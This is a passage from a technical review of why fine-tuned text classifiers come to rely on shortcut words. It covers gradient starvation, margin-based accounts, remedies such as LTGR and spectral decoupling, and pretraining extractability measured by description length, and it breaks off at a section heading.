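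After training, the experimenter would measure each component's response to the planted word. If $x$ and $x'$ are a layer's inputs with the word and with a neutral replacement, component $i$ contributes $\sigma_i\,v_i\cdot(x-x')$ to the difference in the layer's output. The experimenter would then delete the strongest components from one copy of each model, delete the weaker ones from another, and shrink the whole update in a third. They would compare the copies at equal accuracy.

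If deleting the tail of the fully fine-tuned model reduced reliance on the planted word more than uniform shrinking did, that would directly support the tail hypothesis. If shrinking worked equally well, reversion would be enough to explain the smaller gap. If the word sat in the strongest directions under LoRA but in the tail under full fine-tuning, the training method would explain the disagreement. If it sat in the strongest directions under both, the next step would be to make the word less reliable and see whether it moved into weaker directions. The gradient logs would record whether a word that ended up in the tail had small gradients throughout or large ones that faded early.

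## The view that shortcuts are learned first and hold back the rest

Some researchers think shortcuts do harm because models learn them first. Once a model associates "Spielberg" with positive reviews, it already fits most reviews that contain the name, and the small residuals left in those reviews lead it to learn little from the words that actually express sentiment. If they are right, the same shortcut would do less harm if it were introduced later in training, even with an equally large gradient.

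### Gradient starvation

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term gradient starvation in 2018 for a simple case. Every example of a class contains a common feature, a fraction $r$ of them also contains a rare feature, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Either feature alone therefore proves the label. Suppose training stops once a small network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. They prove that an example with only the rare feature then gets a probability of at most

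$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-r\log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\right)}.$$

The rare feature contributes at most $r$ times as much to the log-odds as the common one. If it appears in 10% of the class ($r = 0.1$) and training stops at 99.99% confidence, the rare feature alone can give at most 72% confidence.

The rare feature affects only a tenth of the updates, which alone accounts for the factor $r$. The common feature also shrinks the residual in those updates, which lowers the true figure further. Training can stop at this point only because the common feature occurs in every example. If a few examples contained only the rare feature, their residuals would stay large until the network learned that feature.

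A shortcut can therefore reduce the gradient for other features only in the examples where it appears. "Spielberg" appears in 200 of the 1,000 invented reviews, so it does not affect the gradients from the other 800. Real datasets contain many shortcut words, which together cover more examples. In the Chinese question pairs, 41% of training examples contained a biased word.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested a shortcut that appeared in every training image. They brightened photographs of dogs and darkened photographs of cats, then trained a network on them. The network classified altered test photographs perfectly but got only 43.2% of unaltered ones right, which is worse than guessing.

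In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues give a more general definition. They use the same fixed-kernel approximation in which kernel eigenvalues set the speed of learning. Each feature $j$ has a strength $s_j$ in the training data, and $z_j^*$ is the fully trained model's response to it. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)}<0,$$

which means that a stronger feature 1 would leave the trained model with a weaker response to feature 2. They prove this for cross-entropy loss with weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights), when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and the features overlap slightly in the examples.

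The theorem doesn't depend on which feature the model learns first. As in the bag-of-words model, enough training leads to the same end point regardless of the order, and the derivative compares the end points of training on two slightly different datasets. So the proof shows that a strong feature can displace a weak one, but not that this happens because the model learned the strong feature first.

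In an experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues, a small change to the data made a network ignore a feature. They trained a network with 500 hidden units on points in a plane that it could classify only by using both coordinates. When they moved the two classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could separate them, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. Longer training, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) didn't change this.

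Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the model's scores. With labels $y_i$ coded as 1 and −1, scores $f_i$ and a penalty strength $\kappa$, the loss is

$$\sum_i \log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i f_i}\right)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i f_i^2.$$

Every example now has a finite best score. In the fixed-kernel approximation, the equations for different examples also become independent, so a strong feature no longer affects how well the model learns a weak one.

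### A shortcut that competes with a combination

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, drops the fixed-kernel approximation. Its network forms new hidden features during training, so learning the shortcut first could have lasting effects.

Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is positive if the first two numbers differ and negative if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem. Neither number predicts the label alone, as with "good" and "not good". The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The network has two layers, both trained on a fresh batch of examples at every step.

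LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases. During the very short Phase Ia, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's output weight. The two weights then reinforce each other, much as the head and the word vectors did in the simple neural classifier. This makes the shortcut's weight grow exponentially in Phase Ib, and by the end of that phase the network follows the shortcut on nearly every input.

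Nothing suppresses the XOR signal in these early phases. Its weights also grow exponentially, but they lag behind the shortcut's because the part of the gradient that starts their growth is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$.

Suppression begins in Phase II, which takes up most of the training run. It depends on the margin, the score multiplied by the label, which is positive when the prediction is right. If aligned examples have an average margin of $\gamma$, counterexamples have a margin of about $-\gamma$. Up to a constant factor, the shortcut's weight $w$ then changes at each step by

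$$\Delta w\approx\eta\,w\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{1+e^{\gamma}}-\frac{\lambda}{1+e^{-\gamma}}\right).$$

The first term is the upward push from aligned examples, and the second is the downward push from counterexamples. The growth rate of the XOR signal contains a factor of about $e^{-\gamma}$, so the model learns the signal more slowly as the margins on the aligned examples grow.

The theorem covers a training run about as long as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. As $d$ grows, accuracy at the end of the run approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on counterexamples. The proof requires $\lambda$ to be much smaller than $1/\log d$, so counterexamples must become rarer as the inputs get longer. This condition matters only in Phase II, where it keeps the shortcut's weight growing until the run ends.

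If counterexamples make up a fixed share $\lambda$ of the data, the two pushes eventually balance at $\gamma^*=\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$. With 10% counterexamples this is 2.20, which is also where the weight of "Spielberg" would settle on its own. In simulations with 100 inputs and enough counterexamples, several hidden units learned the XOR signal after about 500 steps. The network ended up with some units for the signal and others for the shortcut, so it learned the task without fully forgetting the shortcut.

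LaBonte and Muthukumar also estimate the delay for an idealized network with one unit. After the shortcut has settled, aligned examples have a residual of $\lambda$ and counterexamples one of $1-\lambda$, which gives an average of $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. If the signal's weight starts at $w_0$, it overtakes the shortcut's weight after a time of about

$$\tau^*=\frac{\log\!\left(\sqrt{\gamma^*}/w_0\right)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\gamma^*},$$

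measured as the learning rate times the number of steps. For $w_0=0.01$, the formula gives these values:

| Share of counterexamples | Average residual after the shortcut settles | Time until the signal overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 | 13 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 404 |

The average residual at the start of training is 0.5, so in this idealized case the shortcut delays the signal without blocking it. The delay is long only if counterexamples are very rare. A training run that ends early would still produce a model that relies on the shortcut.

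A given shortcut word in text should cause a shorter delay, because most examples don't contain it. A pretrained model may also represent "not bad" before fine-tuning begins, whereas the toy network has to learn the combination starting from small random weights. The proof therefore applies best to genuine patterns that the model hasn't learned in pretraining.

### The preference for large margins

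If a genuine feature always predicts the label correctly, a classifier can fit the training data with that feature alone, so it's unclear why it would still rely on a shortcut after long training. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the tendency of cross-entropy training to produce large margins.

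Cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent keeps making the weights larger. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, the direction of its weights approaches that of the max-margin solution, which is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. This favours features with large values, because they need only small weights to produce a given margin.

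In the main example by Puli and colleagues, the genuine input equals the label, 1 or −1. The shortcut input is 10 or −10, and its sign matches the label in 90% of the training examples. To reach a margin of 1, the classifier needs a weight of 1 on the genuine input but only 0.1 on the shortcut. The shortcut has the wrong sign in the other 10% of examples, but the classifier can memorize those using another 298 inputs that contain random noise.

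Puli and colleagues trained this classifier on 1,000 examples until it fitted them all and its loss was around a billionth. They tested it on data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time, and it scored under 40%. It was right on about 90% of new aligned examples and about 30% of new counterexamples. They prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the genuine feature if counterexamples are rare enough, there are enough noise inputs and the shortcut's values are large enough. This can hold even when the classifier has fewer weights than there are training examples. In Li's two-input model, by contrast, a genuine feature that is always right keeps the larger weight, but the two inputs have the same scale and there is no noise to memorize.

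The factor of 10 also gives the shortcut a larger gradient and an early lead. With all weights at zero, the average gradient is −4 on the shortcut's weight and −0.5 on the genuine feature's weight. The score multiplies the shortcut's weight by 10 again, so the shortcut's contribution at first grows 80 times as fast as the genuine feature's. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of large margins from the effects of gradient size and the order in which the features are learned. A word is either present or absent, so it is also unclear what the factor of 10 would correspond to in text. The nearest equivalent may be how much the pretrained model's summary vector changes when the word is present.

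As a remedy, Puli and colleagues propose losses that push all examples towards the same margin. Relying on a shortcut raises the margins of aligned examples and lowers those of counterexamples, so a classifier with equal margins everywhere cannot rely on it. They prove this for their example when there are fewer input dimensions than training examples. One of their four losses is spectral decoupling, which works on this example even though the example violates an assumption in the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues. Puli and colleagues therefore argue that evening out the margins better explains why spectral decoupling helps.

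On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy rose from 60.1% with ordinary training to between 67.8% and 69.9%, depending on the loss. When Puli and colleagues chose the settings without identity labels, accuracy rose from 60.7% to between 65.6% and 67.8%. These results are useful evidence for the remedy on real shortcut words, but weaker evidence for the theory, which assumes that a genuine feature determines every label exactly. That assumption is doubtful here because toxicity labels depend on human judgment.

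Lim and colleagues found a preference for common features in clustered data even with squared error, and they also studied training that controls the margins. A very strong penalty on the scores keeps them all near zero, where cross-entropy loss behaves like squared error. For linear networks, they prove that the relative weights of the features then approach those squared error would produce, so the preference for common features can remain. They saw the same convergence in a small nonlinear network that classified four clusters of points.

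This result is compatible with Puli and colleagues' result. In their example, the genuine input equals the label, so a model trained with squared error would use only that input. In the clustered data, variation within clusters makes equal margins impossible, and common features keep their advantage. Reviews are closer to the clustered data, since "excellent" can be sarcastic or negated. Controlling margins should therefore reduce but not eliminate reliance on a shortcut word.

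### What language models learn early and late

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) made an early measurement of when a pretrained language model learns the counterexamples to a shortcut. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI for 20 passes through the data. The shortcut was word overlap, and the counterexamples were pairs without entailment in which at least 80% of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise. Training loss on the counterexamples took more than 15 passes to get near zero. On held-out data, overall accuracy stopped rising after about 5 passes, while accuracy on counterexamples rose until about the tenth.

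Gradient starvation doesn't directly explain why the counterexamples were learned slowly, since those the model gets wrong have large gradients. More likely causes are their rarity and the opposing gradients from examples that fit the shortcut. Tu and colleagues found only 727 non-entailment examples in MultiNLI in which every word of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise.

The late improvement fits the idea that a shortcut delays the learning of other features. With longer training, BERT scored 62.5% on HANS, compared with 53.8% in earlier work. The improvement also depended on counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues removed the non-entailment examples with the most word overlap, HANS scores fell, and most pretrained models scored close to chance with 6.4% removed. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect.

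Some counterexamples are slow to learn because they are hard. Models trained directly on HANS quickly reached 100% accuracy. On PAWS, a set of question pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, they had trouble reaching 90% even with about 12,000 training examples. So a late rise in accuracy on counterexamples doesn't by itself show that a shortcut was holding the model back.

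In 2021, Du and colleagues reported that BERT-style models favour words with high local mutual information (LMI) and learn shortcut examples first. In 25.3% of MultiNLI training examples, the word with the highest attribution in a BERT classifier was in the top 5% by LMI. In 66.0% of examples, at least one of the three words with the highest attribution was in the top 5%. For FEVER, the figures were 10.8% and 31.4%.

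These percentages are hard to interpret without a figure for randomly chosen words, because the top of the LMI ranking is full of stop words that occur in almost any text. *Less Learn Shortcut*, by Du, Yan and colleagues, includes that comparison. Biased words ranked among the four most influential words about 80% of the time in two test sets and 68% in a third, much more often than random words did.

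Du, Manjunatha and colleagues studied when models learn shortcuts by giving every MultiNLI training example a shortcut score and splitting the data in half by score. When they trained the model on the high-scoring half first, validation accuracy rose quickly, then fell during training on the other half. They concluded that the model learns shortcut examples within the first few iterations of normal training too.

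The conclusion is partly circular because the score counts early learning as a sign of a shortcut. It is higher if the model's prediction and attributions after the first pass already resemble those at the end of training. The curves also cover only the first pass, when BERT was frozen, so they show what a new classification head learns from fixed pretrained vectors. This fits at least as well with the view that pretraining makes some cues easy to use.

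Another of their experiments shows that a model can follow a shortcut without learning less about the task. They put an unusual quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples and fine-tuned DistilBERT. When they added the mark to every test example, the model labelled all of them as entailment. Yet its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI examples was 82.0%, compared with 82.4% for a model trained without the mark. The mark overrode other features wherever it appeared, but it was in only about 3% of the training data, so it couldn't prevent the model from learning those features from the rest.

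The more recent *Reasoning Stabilization Point* (Dhayalkar, 2026) tracks which words a model relies on throughout fine-tuning. Dhayalkar fine-tuned DistilBERT and MiniLM, another small encoder, for five epochs on a sentiment task and a question-answering task. After each epoch, Dhayalkar ranked the words of 500 validation examples by attribution and measured how much the rankings had changed since the previous epoch. The stabilization point is the first epoch at which the average of this change and the next is no greater than the median change for the whole run.

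This point fell at the third pass in every run, probably because of how it is defined. Five passes give four changes, $D_2$ to $D_5$. If each change is smaller than the one before, the median is the average of $D_3$ and $D_4$. That is also the two-pass average starting at the third pass, so the third pass is always the first to qualify.

Dhayalkar added a shortcut marker, tied to the label, to 80% of the training examples. The marker's share of the total attribution peaked around the third pass through the data, so the model's reliance on it kept growing after the first pass. Dhayalkar measured attribution once per pass, so the results don't show what happened in the first few hundred updates.

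After training with markers, the models' best accuracy on validation text without markers was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than after training without markers. So either holding back the genuine features in 80% of the examples did limited damage, or the models learned many of those features before they came to rely on the marker. The 20% of examples without a marker may also have been enough to teach the task.

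### Remedies as tests of the view

If an early shortcut holds back other features, weakening it during training should help the model learn them. Du, Yan and colleagues' method, Less-Learn-Shortcut, gives less weight to every example that contains a biased word. The reduction depends on the share of the word's examples that have its most common label, plus a multiple of the word's frequency. They report that in question matching, NLI and sentiment analysis, the method improves results on adversarial test data and keeps similar accuracy on ordinary data.

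The method slows the learning of a shortcut word without making it less predictive. If all 200 reviews that contain "Spielberg" counted half as much, the word's first gradient would shrink from −80 to −40. But nine out of ten of those reviews would still be positive, so on its own the word's weight would still settle at 2.20. The method also slows the learning of "excellent", which counts as a biased word because all the reviews that contain it are positive. Success with this method fits the idea that fast learning causes harm, but the method shrinks the shortcut's gradient and reduces its early lead at the same time.

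LTGR (long-tailed distribution guided regularizer), from Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, softens the labels of shortcut examples instead. It first fine-tunes an ordinary model, the teacher, and then trains a new copy partly on the teacher's predictions. If the teacher gives label $j$ a probability $p_j$ and the example has a shortcut score $b$ between 0 and 1, the softened target is

$$t_j=\frac{p_j^{\,1-b}}{\sum_k p_k^{\,1-b}}.$$

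Suppose the teacher's probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. A score of 0.5 softens them to about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, and a score of 1 makes them equal. The loss puts 80% of its weight on these softened probabilities and 20% on the true label. For an example with a score of 1, gradient descent therefore pushes the probability of the true label towards 0.47 rather than 1. LTGR thus controls the margin on the examples most likely to contain a shortcut.

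The table gives accuracy for BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI. The hard subset contains test examples that a classifier seeing only the hypothesis gets wrong, so it tests single-word shortcuts better than HANS does.

| Training method | MultiNLI (%) | Hard subset (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 75.4 | 52.2 |
| LTGR | 84.4 | 77.1 | 58.0 |
| LTGR with shortcut scores shuffled among examples | 84.2 | 73.7 | 55.3 |
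| Ordinary loss, most biased examples first | 81.0 | 77.0 | 56.4 |

More than half of the gain on HANS remained when the scores were random, which means that much of it came from softer labels in general. On the hard subset, random scores made the model worse than ordinary training, so it mattered there which examples got softer labels.

Just Train Twice, which Puli and colleagues include in their comparison, depends more directly on early learning. It trains one model, treats that model's mistakes as likely counterexamples, and trains a second model with more weight on them. If the first model has learned little besides the shortcut, its mistakes will mostly be counterexamples. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that the first model must therefore train at least until the end of Phase I. Even if the shortcut is learned first, it is hard to tell when it dominates without knowing what it is. On CivilComments,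 the method reached 69.9% accuracy in the worst group when the researchers used identity labels to choose its settings, but only 53.4% without them, which is below ordinary training.

Yaghoobzadeh and others continue training on examples that the model forgot or never learned, a method that Du, Yan and colleagues use as a comparison. Like Just Train Twice and the longer training by Tu and colleagues, this method gives counterexamples more chances to change the model. If any of the gradient-based explanations is right, that should help somewhat.

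### Whether order matters apart from size

In the theoretical models, the shortcut is learned first because its gradient is larger. In the XOR problem, the signal's initial gradient is smaller than the shortcut's by a factor of $\sqrt d$. In the example by Puli and colleagues, the shortcut's initial gradient is eight times as large as the genuine feature's. Starvation explains why the shortcut then stays ahead in these models.

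The LTGR experiments come close to comparing the two explanations on text. Half of the shortcut score depends on whether the model's most important words have high LMI, a rough guide to the size of a word's first gradient. The other half depends on how early the model settles on its prediction and attributions. Using only the LMI half gave 76.6% on the hard subset, using only the timing half gave 76.5%, and using both gave 77.1%. High-LMI words and early learning may pick out many of the same examples, so these results can't show which of the two causes reliance on shortcuts.

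The method in the last row of the table provides a more direct test, because it keeps the ordinary loss and changes only the order of the examples. If what the model learns first always holds back what it learns later, starting with the most biased examples should increase its reliance on shortcuts. Instead, the model did better than an ordinarily trained one on the hard subset, HANS, and two FEVER test sets designed so that shortcut words don't help, but worse on ordinary MultiNLI examples.

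The most likely reason is that every pass ended with the least biased examples, and the last updates had the most influence on the finished model. Later training could therefore at least partly reverse BERT's early reliance on the shortcut. The experiment doesn't rule out a smaller lasting effect. Detecting one would require comparing models that finished training on the same data in the same order.

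## The view that pretraining decides which shortcuts are used

A pretrained model can distinguish names, negation, praise and much of grammar before it is fine-tuned on labelled examples. On this view, fine-tuning builds few new features and mostly changes how much existing ones affect the predicted label. A film-review classifier comes to rely on "Spielberg" because pretraining makes the name easier to use than the reviewer's opinion. If so, two models with different pretraining could learn different shortcuts from the same reviews.

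### Measuring extractability by description length

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured extractability by minimum description length (MDL). Imagine that a sender and a receiver have the same sentences and the same pretrained model, but only the sender knows which sentences contain a certain feature. MDL is the number of bits the sender needs to pass this on. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, and its predictions shorten the code for the next block:

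$$\mathrm{MDL}=n_1-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\log_2 p_k(\text{labels of block }k+1\mid\text{sentences}).$$

Here $n_1$ is the size of the first block, whose labels take one bit each to encode, and $p_k$ is the classifier trained on the first $k$ of $K$ blocks. The total is lower when the classifier predicts the labels better, so a low MDL means high extractability. For example, with 2,000 sentences and a first block of 100, the total is about 128 bits if the classifier gives every correct label after that block a probability of 0.99, and about 1,078 bits if it gives each only 0.7.

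Lovering and colleagues updated all of the classifier's weights while computing MDL, so their measure is closer to how quickly ordinary fine-tuning learns a feature in isolation than to what a simple probe can extract from a frozen model.

### How many counterexamples a model needs

In the main experiments, the models had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The genuine feature was a rule of grammar that always determined the label, and the shortcut was a property such as sentence length, tense or the presence of certain words. One of the grammar rules was that "ever" usually needs a negation in the right place. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is grammatical, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is ungrammatical even though it contains a negation word.

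Lovering and colleagues built 20 such pairs of features. They started with 2,000 training sentences in which the shortcut and the genuine feature were either both present or both absent, then added counterexamples, which had the shortcut without the genuine feature. They varied the share of counterexamples from 0% to 50% of the data. For each pair, they recorded the lowest share at which the fine-tuned model made almost no errors (an F1 above 0.99). They compared this share with the relative MDL, which is the shortcut's MDL divided by the genuine feature's. A high ratio means the genuine feature is comparatively easy to extract.

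The table gives the rank correlation between the share of counterexamples a model needed and each of three measures of extractability. GloVe is a set of pretrained word vectors, which Lovering and colleagues fed into an LSTM.

| Model | Relative MDL | MDL of the shortcut alone | MDL of the genuine feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 |
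| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 |
| GloVe with LSTM | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 |

The models needed fewer counterexamples when the genuine feature was easier relative to the shortcut. At the highest ratios, they used the genuine feature even when the training data contained no counterexamples. For RoBERTa and GPT-2, the shortcut's MDL alone predicted the result almost as well as the ratio did. This may be because the genuine features all came from three grammatical constructions and so varied less than the shortcuts.

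Some of the shortcuts were words. In the subject-verb agreement data, a grammatical sentence might begin with a word such as "often", or its verb might agree with the nearest noun as well as the subject. The opening word had a lower MDL than the nearest-noun cue in all five models. But words weren't always the easiest shortcut, since sentence length had a lower MDL for some other constructions.

Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show that extractability causes reliance. A related experiment of theirs suggests that pretraining is not the only source of extractability. They trained a small LSTM from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, where the shortcut was that the sequence contained a 2. When the genuine feature was that the sequence contained a 1, counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough for the network to use that feature instead of the shortcut.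 When the genuine feature was that the first number equals the last, the network kept making errors even with many counterexamples. The network had no pretraining, so its architecture must have made the first feature easier to extract.

### The amount of training data

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to predict which feature a model will use with a given amount of data. In this account, a model learns the rule with the shortest total description, which includes both the rule and the corrections for its errors.

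Suppose the genuine rule is always right but takes 500 more bits to describe than the shortcut. If the shortcut is wrong on 20 of 1,000 reviews, correcting its errors takes about 141 bits, so the shortcut gives the shorter description. If it is wrong on 20 of 10,000 reviews, the corrections take 208 bits, and the shortcut's description is still shorter. If it is wrong on 200 of 10,000, the corrections take 1,414 bits, and the genuine rule gives the shorter description. The shortcut is wrong on 2% of reviews in both the first and third cases, so in this example the number of counterexamples matters more than their share.

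In the bag-of-words model, by contrast, copying every review ten times would leave the final weights unchanged. Gradient descent doesn't explicitly search for the shortest description, so the theory needs testing on real networks. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* reports accurate predictions on partly synthetic datasets.

### The same test with reinforcement learning

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with rewards in place of labels. They trained GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews, and rewarded it for positive text if the opening contained a genuine cue and for negative text if it did not. The last column of the table gives the share of counterexamples in the training data at which the model earned a high reward on new counterexamples.

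| Genuine cue | Shortcut | Relative MDL | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | A hyphen at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating out of ten | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| Dollar sign, placed after any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.33 | None |
| Dollar sign, placed before any hash sign | Hash sign | 1.58 | None |
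| A hyphen at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The order is exactly what extractability predicts, but there are only six tasks, and Cruz and colleagues designed the ones with spaces so that one cue would be practically impossible to extract. They also excluded training runs that failed on openings with neither cue.

Success on counterexamples didn't always mean the model had learned the genuine cue. For most tasks with a hard genuine cue, the model still failed when that cue appeared without the shortcut, a combination that never occurred in training. It may have learned to respond only when both cues were present.

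### Changing what happens in pretraining

To show that pretraining causes the preference, researchers have to change the pretraining and keep the fine-tuning data fixed. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 RoBERTa models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the released model, which had seen about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on sentences whose labels fit two rules equally well. For example, the positive sentences might all have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while the negative ones had neither. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules disagreed.

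Models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rule when it was the only one available, but they preferred the surface rule when both were available. Only the released model preferred the grammatical rule with some regularity. More pretraining also reduced the number of counterexamples a model needed to adopt the grammatical rule. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly teaches a model which features matter, since the model learns to represent those features much earlier.

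That conclusion may not conflict with the emphasis on extractability, because Warstadt and colleagues counted a feature as represented if the model could learn it well enough. Two models can both pass that test even if one learns the feature much faster, a difference that MDL would measure. They also used smaller models for some of the smaller pretraining datasets, which weakens the comparison because more pretraining sometimes came with a larger model.

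Pretraining may also protect against shortcut words more directly. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that training a model to predict hidden words from their context makes it less dependent on any one word. A model that has learned to guess a hidden "Spielberg" from the rest of a review can get some of the same information without the name.

### Wrappers around older capabilities

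Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of models whose pretraining they controlled in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They pretrained a small transformer to count letters in artificial strings, then fine-tuned it to count only "b". In the fine-tuning data, some or all of the strings had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a model that could already count "a" could get these strings right by counting "a" and adding one.

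When only 0.1% of the counting tasks in pretraining involved "b", the fine-tuned model generally did well only on strings where this shortcut worked. When 10% or more involved "b", the model could learn to count "b" itself, as long as the shortcut sometimes failed in the fine-tuning data. So pretraining affected whether the model used the shortcut, even with the same fine-tuning data.

The older capability survived in the models that took the shortcut. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count "a" and made it worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call the change a wrapper, a small transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing capability. A linear probe could still recover the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned model's internal representations. Further training on the old task restored perfect accuracy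 within about 3,000 steps, while a comparison model that started from pretraining on "b" took 4,500.

In a more realistic test, they fine-tuned models that wrote short stories to stop including plot twists. After one form of this training, 44% of stories still had a twist, and 30 steps of training to bring twists back raised the share to 81%. In a model that had never seen twists in pretraining, the same number of steps raised the share from 12% to 31%.

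With a wrapper for "Spielberg", the model would recognize the name as before but also link it to the positive label. That would still be amplification, because the model would rely more on the name. But Jain and colleagues did not study shortcut words in a classifier, and larger learning rates sometimes changed the older capability more deeply. They also chose which neurons to remove by how much removing them helped the old task. The result therefore shows that a small edit can restore the capability, but fine-tuning may also have changed other neurons.

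### Word-level influence in large language models

If fine-tuning mostly reuses what pretraining built, a pretrained model's emphasis on exact wording could carry over to the classifier. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found such an emphasis in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They compared each sentence with a paraphrase and a distractor that shared many of its words but meant something else. A layer passed the test if its vectors for the sentence and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the vector for the distractor.

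Both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned versions failed less often in the upper layers, but the failures didn't disappear. The two versions performed similarly up to about the middle layers, and then the instruction-tuned ones improved faster. Even models trained specifically to compare meanings had trouble when the distractor changed only an attribute or a relation.

Rizwan and colleagues infer that pretraining creates much of the influence of wording and that later training doesn't fully remove it. They cite Lovering and colleagues for the idea that fine-tuning reweights existing features, but their tests of sentence similarity involve no training labels and no shortcut. The tests show that wording still influences the representations a classifier would start from, but not that the classifier will use a particular word.

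In another experiment, closer to the effect of a weight update, they edited a fact in a model and measured the side effects on unrelated questions. The most likely next token changed for 56.6% of questions whose wording resembled the edited one and 49.3% of those whose wording didn't. An update can therefore affect questions with shared words more, as in the bag-of-words model, although the difference was modest and the editing method was not ordinary fine-tuning.

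Their results also suggest that a word can be influential even where it is hard to extract. A linear probe had the most trouble identifying the input word in the middle layers, which is roughly where shared wording caused the most failures.

### Competitions between two features

Experiments from 2026 with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, provide the strongest evidence against a simple version of the extractability view. The researchers defined 37 text features, such as emotional tone, first-person voice and the presence of the planted word "walnut", and made them compete in pairs. Each pair gives a two-by-two grid of passages. For tone and "walnut", the passages are emotional or neutral, with or without the word.

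The classifier trains on only two of the four kinds of passage, for example emotional passages with "walnut", labelled X, and neutral passages without it, labelled Y. Both features predict the label perfectly. The test uses the other two kinds, where the features predict different labels. If the classifier labels a neutral passage with "walnut" as X, it is relying on the word.

The researchers gave each feature $A$ a strength $s_A$, much like a chess rating, chosen so that differences in strength match the outcomes as closely as possible:

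$$d_{AB}\approx s_A-s_B,$$

where $d_{AB}$ is the average log-odds by which the classifier favours $A$ over $B$ on the test passages. For pairs left out when they estimated the strengths, this predicted the winner 92.4% of the time after fine-tuning. The ranking also carried over to other language models, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.92.

This part supports the view that pretraining matters. Both features occur in the same training examples and are equally reliable, so they would get identical gradients in the bag-of-words model, which would rely on them equally. When a network consistently relies more on one feature, the reason must be how it represents and learns them. But the design doesn't isolate pretraining, because the models also have similar architectures.

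A comparison with linear probes is evidence against the simple version of this view. The researchers trained a probe on the same passages, using the pretrained model's activations averaged over all tokens. The probe's winners were even more predictable, at 96.5%, but they often differed from the fine-tuned model's. The correlation between the probe's strengths and the fine-tuned model's was 0.63 across features. Across pairs, the correlation between outcomes was 0.52, so the probe's outcomes account for only about 27% of the variation in the fine-tuned model's. If extractability means what a linear probe can read from the average activation, it is a poor guide to which feature fine-tuning will strengthen.

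The correlation depends heavily on where the probe reads the activations. The researchers also measured how much each feature changed the activation at the prompt's last token, where the model is about to answer, and this correlated with fine-tuned strength at 0.85. A fine-tuned classifier needs the information at that position, so a feature that is prominent throughout the passage may matter less than one that already affects the last token. These results don't contradict Lovering and colleagues, whose MDL classifier could change all its weights. The 2026 experiments did not measure MDL, so they leave open whether it would predict the fine-tuned strengths better.

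Other results are harder to explain with one fixed number per feature. Naming a feature in the prompt usually made the fine-tuned classifier rely on it more, although the probe's results on the passage barely changed. Reversing which values were paired sometimes changed which feature the model learned. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but one trained to distinguish confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, repeating the training on the same data sometimes changed which one the model learned, and in about 40% of runs the model gave almost every passage the same label.

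The researchers also added counterexamples and found, as in the description-length example, that the number of counterexamples mattered rather than their share of the data. An AI system carried out most of the work, and the researchers did not review its code in detail. They think the overall account has about an 80% chance of being right, but that it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong.

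### Planted tokens with no prior meaning

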